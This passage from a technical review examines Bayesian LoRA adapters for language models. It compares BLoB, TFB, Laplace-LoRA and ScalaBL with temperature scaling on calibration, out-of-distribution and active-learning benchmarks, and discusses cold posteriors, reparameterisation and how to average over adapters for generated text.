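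Restricting the noise to the output layer makes prediction much faster, because the earlier layers run only once. On the six datasets combined, answering all the test questions took 118 seconds without sampling, 1,114 seconds with ten samples of the full adapter and 182 seconds with ten samples of the output layer. ECE was 4.7 points without sampling and 1.1 points with either kind of sampling.

### Cold posteriors

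Several of these methods change the balance between the two terms of the ELBO. Multiplying the KL term by a number T gives

E_q[log p(D | θ)] − T × KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

With T = 1, the target is the Bayesian posterior. Setting T below 1 is equivalent to counting each training example 1/T times, which narrows the distribution in directions the data constrain. In the one-weight example, with a curvature of 15 and λ = 1, the variance is 1/16 when T = 1 and 1/151 when T = 0.1.

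Florian Wenzel and colleagues showed in 2020 how much this can matter. They used a closely related definition, in which T divides the whole log posterior, including the prior:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T), where U(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ)

They used methods similar to Langevin dynamics to sample from these distributions for an image classifier and a film review classifier. At T = 1, the Bayesian model average predicted worse than a single network from ordinary training. It did better only at temperatures well below 1. This cold posterior effect is awkward for Bayesian deep learning because T = 1 should give the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood describe the problem correctly.

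Researchers have offered several explanations for why lower temperatures help. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the standard Gaussian prior was at fault. Aitchison argued in 2020 that image benchmarks keep only pictures whose labels people agree on, so each label carries more evidence than the usual likelihood assumes, and a lower temperature corrects for this. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled from image classifiers' posteriors with a more accurate method that used far more computation. They found no need for cooling when they trained without data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images. If these explanations are right, a low temperature compensates for a misspecified model, and its benefit is not evidence that Bayesian averaging fails.

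BLoB also changes the balance between the KL term and the fit to the data. Wang and colleagues divide the KL term among the batches in a cycle, with weights that add up to 1 and double with each batch so that the model can fit the data first. They also vary the cycle length to make datasets of different sizes behave alike, and this changes T. For 640 training examples, their formula gives a cycle of about 1,270 examples, so the KL term counts once for every two passes over the data and T is about 0.5. For BoolQ's 9,430 examples, the cycle is about 3,640 and T is about 2.6.

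Even these values are only nominal, because BLoB uses AdamW for the likelihood and plain gradient descent, with a learning rate 100 times higher, for the KL term. Only AdamW rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the point where the two updates cancel is generally not the maximum of the ELBO, at T = 1 or any other single temperature. Wang and colleagues justify the schedule by its results and its stability across datasets. BLoB trained for five passes without the change in cycle length was still much better calibrated than plain LoRA on all six datasets, so the method does not depend on this adjustment.

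TFB's procedure has no KL term, and Shi and colleagues justify this omission with a theorem. The theorem assumes that the average loss is a convex function of σ over the search range, and that the prior is centred on the trained weights and wider than that range. Then for every weight on the KL term, there is a tolerance at which TFB's search returns the same σ as minimising the average loss plus the weighted KL term. Shi and colleagues call this minimisation generalised variational inference, a framework in which users may choose the loss, the divergence and its weight. The objective matches ordinary variational inference only when the KL weight is one divided by the dataset size.

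The theorem does not specify which temperature corresponds to a tolerance of 0.3%, but it can be estimated roughly. Suppose P weights share one standard deviation σ, far below that of the prior, and the loss summed over the training set rises in proportion to σ². At the best σ, this loss has then risen by T × P/2. On Llama-3.1-8B, P is about 2.1 million, so at T = 1 the loss would rise by more than a million nats. On Winogrande-small, TFB allows a rise of at most 640 × 0.69 × 0.003 = 1.3 nats, since 0.69 is the highest possible loss on a model's own answer to a two-option question. The implied temperature is about one millionth.

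Part of the reason is that all directions share a single σ. The true posterior is wide in the many directions that the 640 questions leave undetermined and narrow in the few that they determine. A single σ cannot match both, and at T = 1 the undetermined directions would push it so high that the noise would ruin the model.

TFB differs from a posterior in two other ways. First, the search uses the adapter's own answers as labels for its 500 questions, so σ measures how robust those answers are to noise, whether or not they are correct. Second, a posterior should narrow as data accumulate, but the tolerance does not depend on the number of training examples. For ordinary adapters, the search chose values of σ between 0.0038 and 0.0045 on all six datasets, although the largest has 15 times as many training examples as the smallest. If each example were equally informative, a posterior governed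 by the data would be almost four times narrower on the largest dataset than on the smallest.

Shi and colleagues' defence is therefore correct but weak, because almost any amount of noise is optimal at some temperature. TFB's σ is better understood as a control on overall confidence, like the temperature in temperature scaling, except that weight noise affects some questions more than others.

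## Whether Bayesian adapters beat simpler calibration

Temperature scaling fits one number on held-out questions and does not change the adapter. A posterior over the adapter is worth the extra work only if it achieves something temperature scaling cannot. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found temperature scaling "very competitive" with Laplace-LoRA. The broadest comparison since then is Bayesian Adaptation Gym, a benchmark and code library that Samplawski and colleagues released in June 2026.

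The benchmark runs nine methods in one code base: ordinary LoRA with and without weight decay, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB. The text models are from the Qwen3 family and have between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. Three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have 2, 4 and 8 billion. Unless stated otherwise, each run trains rank-8 adapters for 5,000 steps with four questions per step, the sampling methods average ten predictions, and the results are means over four random seeds. Changing the rank to 4, 16 or 32 made little difference. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, so a method that needs retuning for newer models may look worse than it is.

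Four of the five people who wrote the benchmark also created ScalaBL, which the benchmark lists among the three most promising methods, with BLoB and TFB. But it also reports results in which ScalaBL does worse than ordinary LoRA. Its main advice is that anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling instead.

### Tests with little to learn

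Samplawski and colleagues mainly criticise earlier work for using datasets with little "headroom", meaning that fine-tuning hardly improves the model. Qwen3-8B answered 91.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% afterwards, though their detailed results show 91.2% afterwards too. They found much the same on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. They argue that on such data a Bayesian adapter is mostly a compute-intensive way to calibrate a model on questions it could already answer.

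On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling improved calibration about as well as the Bayesian adapters did. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it cut ECE from 5.6 to 3.3 points and NLL from 0.35 to 0.22. BLoB had the same rounded scores, and TFB was slightly worse on both. ScalaBL was slightly better, with an ECE of 2.6 points and an NLL of 0.21.

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), from a second group, repeats part of this comparison by running the benchmark's nine implementations on Qwen3-4B. On OpenBookQA, its NLL for every method was within 0.02 of the original figure. It reports 0.293 for temperature scaling, 0.299 for BLoB and 0.285 for ScalaBL. This confirms that the numbers are repeatable, but rerunning the same code would not reveal a mistake in the implementations.

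Sahin and colleagues also tested their own method, RA-LMC, which samples adapters by adding noise to gradient steps (Langevin sampling). They observed that gradients from small batches of questions are occasionally far from the true gradient, so RA-LMC combines several estimates to limit the influence of extreme ones. It had the lowest NLL on OpenBookQA, 0.264. Their convergence proofs do not cover the version they ran on language models, which uses the AdamW optimiser instead of the step-size rule they analysed.

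Samplawski and colleagues added datasets to leave more room for improvement. In Circuit Logic, the model must give the output of a randomly generated Boolean circuit drawn in text characters. In SymbolicRegressionQA, it is given a plot and must choose which of four formulas produced it. SLAKE has yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and MathVerse has mathematics problems with diagrams. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight models.

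| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | NLL, ordinary LoRA | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, BLoB | NLL, ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 51.1 | 76.0 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 4.76 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 78.9 | 89.2 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
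| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 38.7 | 84.2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 67.3 | 96.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The two datasets with large training sets have plenty of headroom, but the Bayesian adapters gain nothing there. Ordinary LoRA was already well calibrated on both, with an ECE of 2.7 points on Circuit Logic and 1.6 on SymbolicRegressionQA, and ScalaBL made both ECE and NLL worse. On the four smaller datasets, ordinary LoRA was badly overconfident whether or not it had learned much from fine-tuning. The low-headroom criticism of what earlier tests measured is therefore fair, but headroom does not predict where a Bayesian adapter helps, and the size of the training set is a much better predictor.

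The room for improvement on Circuit Logic is also smaller than it looks. The untuned model's accuracy was 38.7%, well below chance for questions with two possible answers. In another experiment from the benchmark, several models scored exactly 61.3% on the same circuits with every random seed, and the two figures add up to 100%. Probably one of the two answers is correct for 61.3% of the circuits, and the untuned model always gave the other one. If so, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 45 points over the untuned model, but by only 23 points over always giving the more common answer.

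Some methods improved accuracy on MathVerse, where fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA had taught the model almost nothing. ScalaBL reached 58.4%, an ensemble of ten adapters 57.1% and BLoB 56.9%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary LoRA. Temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy because it never changes the model's answer.

Laplace-LoRA was the least reliable method. It raised the 8-billion-weight model's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 7.9 to 42.9 points, and ECE on ARC-Easy was 35.1 points. The model was 87.9% accurate on ARC-Challenge, so it must have been underconfident there. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 45%. The failure resembles the earlier ones in which the marginal likelihood led to too small a λ.

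### The effect of training-set size

Winogrande allows a more direct test because its training sets come in several sizes, each containing the smaller ones, and all share one test set. Each table cell gives the NLL of Qwen3-8B, then its ECE in points.

| Method | 160 questions | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 3.03 / 26.4 | 2.61 / 22.7 | 1.42 / 17.0 | 0.36 / 5.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 / 13.2 | 0.58 / 12.6 | 0.52 / 10.3 | 0.37 / 5.8 |
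| Deep ensemble | 2.54 / 25.2 | 1.80 / 19.8 | 0.74 / 11.9 | 0.36 / 5.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 / 17.7 | 0.61 / 18.9 | 0.47 / 9.9 | 0.34 / 2.3 |
| TFB | 2.06 / 23.1 | 1.87 / 19.9 | 0.99 / 14.0 | 0.36 / 4.1 |
| BLoB | 0.72 / 12.6 | 0.61 / 10.8 | 0.44 / 6.6 | 0.36 / 3.5 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 / 15.2 | 0.65 / 12.5 | 0.44 / 4.1 | 0.39 / 2.3 |

BLoB's NLL is 2.3 lower than ordinary LoRA's with 160 training questions, but the two are almost equal with 10,234. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when the training set is small, which fits Aitchison's prediction that the opportunity shrinks as datasets grow.

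However, training ran for the same number of steps at every dataset size. Those steps covered 20,000 questions, which is 125 passes over the smallest set and two over the largest. The small sets therefore combine little data with heavy repetition, and repetition alone makes a model overconfident. Stopping earlier is a simple remedy, and it removed most of BLoB's advantage in NLL when Wang and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-2-7B.

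The comparison with temperature scaling is not fair either. Winogrande has no validation set, so Samplawski and colleagues built one from 30,164 questions that appear only in its largest training set. Someone with 160 training questions would not have another 30,164 labelled ones for fitting a temperature. If they did, they would train on them, since training on 10,234 questions raised accuracy from 71.7% to 85.9%.

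These validation questions also seem to differ from the test questions. With 10,234 training questions, temperature scaling made NLL slightly worse on all five sizes of Qwen3. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so if the two sets were alike, a temperature fitted to so many questions should not do worse than no scaling. Temperature scaling therefore had far too many labels in this experiment, and they may not have been representative of the test set.

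Fitting a temperature takes far fewer examples. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, note that a model with one parameter is unlikely to overfit, but they describe one way it can happen with a small validation set. If the model answers every validation question correctly, the best temperature is zero, which makes the scaled model certain of every answer. A model with 92.4% accuracy, like Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, has about a one in five chance of answering 20 validation questions without an error. Forbidding temperatures below 1 is a simple safeguard, because scaling can then never raise the model's confidence.

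When Yang and colleagues took the validation questions out of the training set, which is more realistic for a small dataset, Laplace-LoRA kept only a small lead in NLL.

A model can also have low calibration error without having learned the task. With 640 training questions, BLoB reduced the ECE of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 40.1 to 1.6 points, but the model's accuracy was 50.1% and its NLL was 0.694, about the same as giving both answers equal probability. Ordinary LoRA reached 57.4% accuracy. BLoB's noise and prior apparently outweighed the little there was to learn from the data here.

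### Time and memory at prediction

Temperature scaling needs only one pass through the network per question. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB need one pass per sample, and Samplawski and colleagues found all of them much slower than ordinary LoRA, with none clearly faster than the others. ScalaBL uses only eight random numbers per layer, but this does not reduce the number of passes, because changing any layer's adapter means running the rest of the network again. Training time is less of a problem, since a typical run took between 5 and 20 minutes.

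Lin and colleagues report that going from four samples to two cuts Bayesian-LoRA's answering time from 2.8 to 1.5 times that of ordinary LoRA. They also offer a mode that adds no delay by merging the posterior's mean into the base weights, but this turns the model back into a point estimate.

All the methods except Laplace-LoRA used almost the same amount of memory, because they process their samples one after another. Laplace-LoRA used far more, and its memory use grew quickly with model size. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who reported a memory overhead of 1% to 5%.

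Both findings can be right because they concern different stages. Yang and colleagues measured memory during training, while they collected the curvature estimates. Training already keeps each layer's intermediate results in memory to compute gradients, so storing some small matrices as well makes little difference. Samplawski and colleagues measured it during prediction. An ordinary prediction computes no gradients and can discard intermediate results as it goes, but Laplace-LoRA needs gradients to compute a new Jacobian for each question. This computation also makes it slower than ordinary LoRA, even though it does not run the network ten times.

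### Confidence and ranking

Uncertainty estimates can be used to state how likely an answer is to be right, which requires confidence to match accuracy. They can also be used to rank answers, so that a person can check the ones most likely to be wrong. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which answers to check.

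On questions with two options, temperature scaling can fix the first but has no effect on the second. If the logits differ by m, the confidence in the preferred answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−|m|/T))

For yes-or-no questions, a larger gap between the two logits gives higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling never changes how the questions rank by confidence. A hospital that sends the least certain tenth of its questions about scans to a radiologist would send the same ones before and after scaling. Two questions with equal gaps get equal confidence at any temperature, but a posterior can give them different confidences if one answer depends on weights that the training data left undetermined, as in the two-weight example for Laplace-LoRA.

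With more than two options, a temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, but the change depends only on how the remaining probability is spread, not on how familiar the questions are. Suppose one question has logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 2, 0, −20 and −20. The model's confidence is 0.95 on the first and 0.88 on the second. A temperature of 2 reduces these to 0.71 and 0.73, so the second now ranks higher.

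Temperature scaling is limited in this way because it has only one parameter. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only adjustment linear in the logits that never changes the model's answer. They also describe a nonlinear alternative in which a small neural network chooses a temperature for each input. Such a network could assign different confidence to two questions with the same logits, without using a posterior. But it would have to learn from held-out data when to lower confidence, and it might not recognise kinds of questions missing from that data. A posterior is supposed to become uncertain on such questions without having seen examples of them.

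It is hard to tell from the benchmark's usual measures whether Bayesian adapters rank questions better. ECE doesn't measure ranking, and NLL combines it with calibration. As a rough check, a model's confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones if its NLL is lower than it would be if every answer had the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy.

On Winogrande-small, this constant confidence would give BLoB an NLL of 0.54, better than its actual 0.61. Temperature scaling also had a worse NLL than its constant confidence would give, 0.58 against 0.55. With 2,558 training questions, BLoB's NLL was 0.44, better than the 0.46 from constant confidence, so its confidence had become informative. Temperature scaling was still worse, at 0.52 against 0.48, though its validation questions may partly explain this.

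SLAKE is a cleaner comparison, since its questions have two possible answers and its validation set is only about a fifth as large as its training set. The temperature-scaled 8-billion-weight model had an NLL of 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the constant, so the ordinary adapter already ranked questions usefully. BLoB did no better, at 0.28. With the 4-billion-weight model, BLoB was ahead, at 0.24 against 0.26 in Samplawski and colleagues' runs and 0.24 against 0.28 in Sahin and colleagues'. Some of this advantage may reflect better ranking, but it is small and did not appear with the largest model.

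Even where BLoB is ahead, its mean weights could be the cause rather than the averaging over samples. Fitting a temperature to BLoB's mean would help to separate the two. *C-LoRA* (2025) reports a similar test of its own method, whose noise depends on the question. Without sampling but with a fitted temperature, C-LoRA had the best or second-best ECE on four of the six usual datasets, including 4.0 points on Winogrande-small. The fitted temperature did not always help, and in one case on OpenBookQA it raised ECE from 4.0 to 6.3 points.

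### Unfamiliar questions and noisy images

The standard argument for a posterior is that a temperature fitted to one kind of question will be wrong for another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes fitted temperatures as highly dataset-specific and poor at generalising, and proposes learning them together with the model's weights instead.

Samplawski and colleagues ran a version of the usual test, and their results give this argument little support. They trained adapters and fitted the temperature on OpenBookQA, then tested the models on five subjects from a corrected version of MMLU. The table gives the NLL for Qwen3-8B. Assigning equal probabilities to all four options would give an NLL of 1.39.

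| Method | Biology | Computer science | Chemistry | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.56 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.64 | 1.69 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| BLoB | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| ScalaBL | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL in every subject except biology. It also beat BLoB in all five subjects with the 4-billion and 14-billion-weight models. With the smaller models, the two were roughly level. The fitted temperature was still too low for the new questions, where ECE was between 8 and 17 points, compared with 3.3 on OpenBookQA. BLoB's noise also grew too little to make up for the unfamiliar material, and its ECE reached 22 points in physics.

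Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test, since the scores depend mainly on what the base model already knew. They prefer to change how a question looks while keeping the reasoning the same, so they trained models on Boolean circuits written as formulas and tested them on circuits drawn as diagrams. Temperature scaling raised Qwen3-4B's NLL on the diagrams from 0.77 to 0.85. The model was right on 61.3% of them, apparently by always giving the same answer. It had been slightly underconfident on the formulas, so the fitted temperature must have been below 1, which made it more confident on diagrams it could not read. BLoB's NLL was 0.68, close to the 0.67 one would get by knowing only how often each answer is correct.

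With the 8-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling made almost no difference to NLL on the diagrams. BLoB had a lower NLL than ordinary LoRA (0.58 against 0.62), but this came with higher accuracy (74.0% against 64.5%) and worse calibration (an ECE of 14.5 points against 10.8).

Samplawski and colleagues tested the methods on SLAKE scans with added random noise, whose standard deviation went up to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, they measured the entropy of each model's predictions on the questions it got wrong, where higher entropy is better. Ordinary LoRA's wrong predictions remained confident, while those of BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

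This measure cannot distinguish a model that detects the noise from one that is less confident about everything. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature increases the entropy of every classification, which for temperature scaling includes right answers and undamaged images. Comparing entropy on right and wrong answers would be more informative, as would measuring the disagreement between samples, the part of the uncertainty that only a posterior provides.

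### Choosing which questions to label

Active learning uses that disagreement directly. A model starts with a few labelled examples and selects which others a person should label next. For Bayesian adapters, Samplawski and colleagues score the candidate questions by BALD, the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition. Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed BALD for this purpose in 2011.

Suppose two formulas look the same over the range of a plot, so every sampled adapter gives each a probability of 0.5. The BALD score is zero because the samples agree, and the model would learn little from a label, but the entropy is still high. A method that uses a point estimate has no disagreement between samples to measure, so it has to select plots by entropy and may waste labels on ambiguous ones like this.

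Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SymbolicRegressionQA with the 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. They started with ten random labelled questions. In each round, they trained a new adapter for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 random questions from the unlabelled pool, and added the ten with the highest scores to the training set. For temperature scaling and ordinary LoRA, with and without weight decay, the score was entropy.

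Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by deep ensembles and TFB, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA suffered because a few dozen questions give a poor estimate of the curvature. Temperature scaling is also impractical for this task because the dataset's validation set has 1,000 labelled questions, a hundred times as many as the model starts with, and active learning is meant to avoid labelling that many.

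They regard this as the clearest case for Bayesian adapters in the benchmark. But it does not establish that selecting questions by disagreement produced better ones, because the Bayesian methods differed from the point estimates in both how they were trained and how they selected questions. An adapter that resists overfitting will have a better NLL after training on a few dozen questions, however they were chosen. Samplawski and colleagues similarly suggest that ScalaBL succeeds because its small random subspace acts as a useful regulariser. Training every method on the same randomly chosen questions would measure that effect, and any further gain from BALD could then count as evidence that the posterior can identify what the model has not learned.

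## What a posterior over an adapter leaves out

A posterior over an adapter covers only the uncertainty that remains about the adapter's weights after fine-tuning. All the sampled adapters run on the same base model and inherit its mistakes. Most of these posteriors also cover only one region of good weights. Nearly all the published tests score a single answer token, although people mostly use language models to write text.

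### Errors in the frozen base weights

Samplawski and colleagues write the Bayesian model average for an adapter as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ

Δ stands for the adapter's matrices A and B, and D for the fine-tuning data. The integral is over Δ alone, with the base weights W₀ held fixed, so it leaves out any uncertainty about W₀ that remains after pretraining.

Suppose a pretrained model, asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, gives Sydney a logit of 5 and Canberra a logit of 0. Its probability for Sydney, the wrong answer, is then 0.993. Someone fine-tunes the model on the 640 questions of Winogrande-small, none of which mentions Australia. If the adapter has no effect on these logits, ten sampled adapters all give Sydney a probability of 0.993. Because the samples agree exactly, the usual decomposition of uncertainty gives an epistemic uncertainty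 of zero, even though the model's answer is wrong.

The adapter may well affect the logit, because it changes layers that process every question. If the noise gives the logit a variance of 4, the probit approximation lowers the logit to 3.12 and the confidence to 0.96. But the model's true belief that the capital of France is Paris and not Lyon loses just as much confidence if its logit has the same mean and variance. The variance reflects what the fine-tuning data left uncertain, not whether the model learned the fact correctly in pretraining.

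At rank 8, BLoB's noise reaches only eight of the 4,096 directions in each column of weights, so Samplawski and colleagues are right only in a narrow sense when they write that an adapter posterior still captures uncertainty in the full weight space. Wang and colleagues give the prior the same gap, so for a given B it rules out any correction to the pretrained weights in the other directions. Both groups also attach adapters only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers and to the output layer. They leave out the feed-forward layers, although experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 suggested that models rely on those layers to recall facts.

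The conditional posterior can be defended as an answer to a narrower question, provided the model's predictions depend mainly on what it learns from the fine-tuning labels. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on labelled scans, for example, wants to know how far those labels settle the task, and it usually has no access to the pretraining data anyway. This defence is weak when a model fine-tuned on elementary science faces college physics, where the base model's knowledge decides most answers. Even a posterior over all the weights, if it were feasible to compute, would miss the Sydney error if the pretraining text repeated it often enough.

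### One region of good weights

Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and IVON each fit a single Gaussian around one solution. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts translation quality by comparing four models sampled from one IVON posterior with an ensemble of four separately trained models. In each case, they generated a pool of candidate translations and kept the one most similar to the rest.

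For small German-to-English models trained from scratch, the posterior mean scored 36.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The four samples scored 35.8 and the ensemble 38.3. The gap between the samples and the ensemble was much smaller for LoRA adapters on Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. Translating from English to German, the mean scored 19.7, the samples 20.9 and the ensemble 21.2. Daheim and colleagues suggest that adapters explore a smaller space, and that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to end in the same region. A single Gaussian therefore scores only slightly lower than an ensemble of adapters. But if they are right about the shared region, the ensemble is nearly as local as the Gaussian, and the comparison can't show whether good adapters exist elsewhere.

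The other difficulty is that different weights can compute the same function. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, illustrate this with a two-weight network, where dividing one weight by a positive number and multiplying the other by it leaves the function unchanged. LoRA allows the same rescaling, since (B/α)(αA) = BA.

The smallest possible adapter has one weight b and one weight a, and its output is b × a × x. The pairs (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) both output x. Exact Bayesian inference averages over all pairs, so its result doesn't depend on which one the optimiser found. The Laplace approximation is centred on the pair the optimiser found. With a single training example at x = 1 and a loss whose curvature in the output is 1, the gradient of the output with respect to (b, a) is (1, 1) for the first pair and (10, 0.1) for the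 second. If λ = 1, the variance of the output at x = 1 is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second.

Choosing λ by marginal likelihood does not remove the dependence on scale. MacKay's formula gives λ = 0.41 for (1, 1) and 0.01 for (0.1, 10), because it divides by the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay would push training towards the balanced pair, but Yang and colleagues trained without it. TFB handles rescaling by adjusting the noise in A to the size of B. BLoB's objective also depends on the scale, because its prior on A has a fixed width, but training can settle on the scale that gives the best value of the objective.

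The same toy adapter shows why Laplace-LoRA replaces the network with a linear approximation. At (1, 1), raising b and lowering a by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the training example adds no curvature in that direction and the posterior keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. A step of that length leads to about (1.71, 0.29), whose product is 0.5, so the output on the training example halves. This happens because the pairs that leave the output unchanged lie on a curve, while the Gaussian extends along a straight line tangent to it. The linearised network still outputs 1 after this step.

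Roy and colleagues prove that noise in such directions causes the underfitting long observed when people sample weights from a Laplace posterior. They found less underfitting when there was more training data per weight. With 640 questions and 6 million adapter weights, Winogrande-small is close to the worst case, so linearisation is a sensible precaution. But it treats equivalent weights as equivalent only for infinitesimally small steps. The linearised method takes a single step, whereas Roy and colleagues propose following the curve in many small ones, which fitted better in their experiments. On a language model, each extra step would require new curvature calculations.

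*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) offers a partial defence, arguing that the Laplace marginal likelihood does not depend on the choice of coordinates if one carries a change of coordinates through the whole derivation. This resolves the problem for the same weights expressed in different units, but not for (1, 1) and (0.1, 10), which are different points under one fixed prior. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still lists both the underfitting and the dependence on parameterisation as problems for the Laplace approximation.

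### Text longer than one token

When a model writes a longer text instead of picking one answer token, there are two ways to average over adapters. One can keep the same sampled adapter for a whole response and average the probabilities of complete responses:

p(y | x) = E_θ[ Π p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x, θ) ]

Or one can average the adapters' predictions at every token and multiply the averages:

p(y | x) = Π E_θ[ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x, θ) ]

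Here Π multiplies over the tokens t, and E_θ averages over sampled weights.

Averaging the adapters' predictions at every token gives different results from letting each adapter write its whole answer. For example, one sampled adapter might give probability 0.9 to a bridge having opened in 1932 and 0.9 to its being 503 metres long, while another gives 0.9 to 1923 and 0.9 to 530 metres. Each gives the remaining 0.1 to the other's figure. If we average at every token, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25. If each adapter writes its whole answer, "1932 and 503" has a probability of (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/2 = 0.41, and "1932 and 530" only 0.09. Averaging token by token therefore makes the second combination almost three times as likely, although both adapters give it a low probability.

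The mistake is ignoring which adapter probably generated the beginning. Once "1932" has been generated, the first adapter should have a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. With those weights, the probability of 503 metres is 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 0.41.

Yang and Zhang (2025) make this argument for keeping the sample fixed in *Many Minds from One Model*. They add random offsets after a pretrained model's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network, and hold the offsets constant for each response. Storing the offsets takes less than a megabyte, whereas they estimate that storing fixed dropout masks for a 7-billion-weight model would take about 14 gigabytes. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method scored about the same as ordinary sampling when each model had one attempt at a question, and better when only one of several attempts had to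 be correct. That is evidence of useful variety, but the experiment compares the method with a model without weight noise, so it doesn't test fixed noise against resampled noise. The noise also isn't a fitted posterior, because the user chooses its size, and it doesn't measure the uncertainty that remains after pretraining.

Daheim and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on ensembles of small translation models, and neither was consistently better. When they built the candidates by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial translations at every step, averaging at each token scored 38.6 BLEU and averaging over whole translations scored 38.3. With randomly sampled candidates, the scores were 34.6 and 36.0 respectively, though the whole-translation method also made four times as many comparisons between candidates. The source sentence determines most of the facts in a translation,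 so the problem with the bridge may matter more in open-ended writing.

Their main method avoids string probabilities altogether. From a pool H of generated texts it selects

y* = the y′ in H with the highest Σ u(y, y′), summed over every y in H

where u scores the similarity of two texts. Ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding fills H from one model, while Daheim and colleagues fill it from several sampled adapters. For the same amount of decoding work, this improved translation by about one BLEU point on Gemma-2B. On news summaries, the samples did slightly worse than an ordinary adapter trained with AdamW, both in overlap with the reference summaries (33.4 against 33.6) and on an automatic test of factual consistency (26.1 against 27.5). They also used the similarity scores to decide when a small translation model should withhold its answer. A single model already did this well with sampled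 candidates, and adding models improved it further.

The probability of a text is a poor measure of whether it is true, whichever average one uses. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.95, the whole passage has a probability of 0.6%, even if every statement in it is correct. This is because the model divides its probability among all the ways of wording a fact. Disagreement between adapters, measured by mutual information, can likewise be as high over the choice between "large" and "big" as over a date. And once a model has written that Sydney is Australia's capital, the words that follow from this error can all be highly probable.

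There is still little evidence on generated text. Wang and colleagues list generation as a limitation of BLoB that needs further investigation. Lin and colleagues tested Bayesian-LoRA on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With two samples, it reduced NLL per token from 1.75 to 1.66 and ECE from 1.48 to 1.41 points. The ordinary adapter's ECE was already so low that there was little room to improve it. Good calibration in predicting the next word also doesn't show that the claims a model generates are well calibrated.

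Bayesian-LoRA's results on competition mathematics are more impressive, especially compared with other methods. On Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the paper's chain-of-thought version of ECE to 5.8 points, compared with 7.1 for Laplace-LoRA, 8.4 for BLoB and 10.7 for temperature scaling. BLoB also lost 2.6 points of accuracy. Temperature scaling did far better than this on most multiple-choice tests, so a single temperature may be too crude for long reasoning. The method's creators ran this comparison themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

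The problem takes another form in diffusion language models, because they can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* uses a Laplace-LoRA posterior to decide which position to fill next, which token to put there, and how many positions to fill at once. The method needs no fine-tuning, since the mean of the posterior is the released model. It improved the calibration of confidence in whole sequences, at some settings without reducing task performance.

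### Methods that need only the outputs

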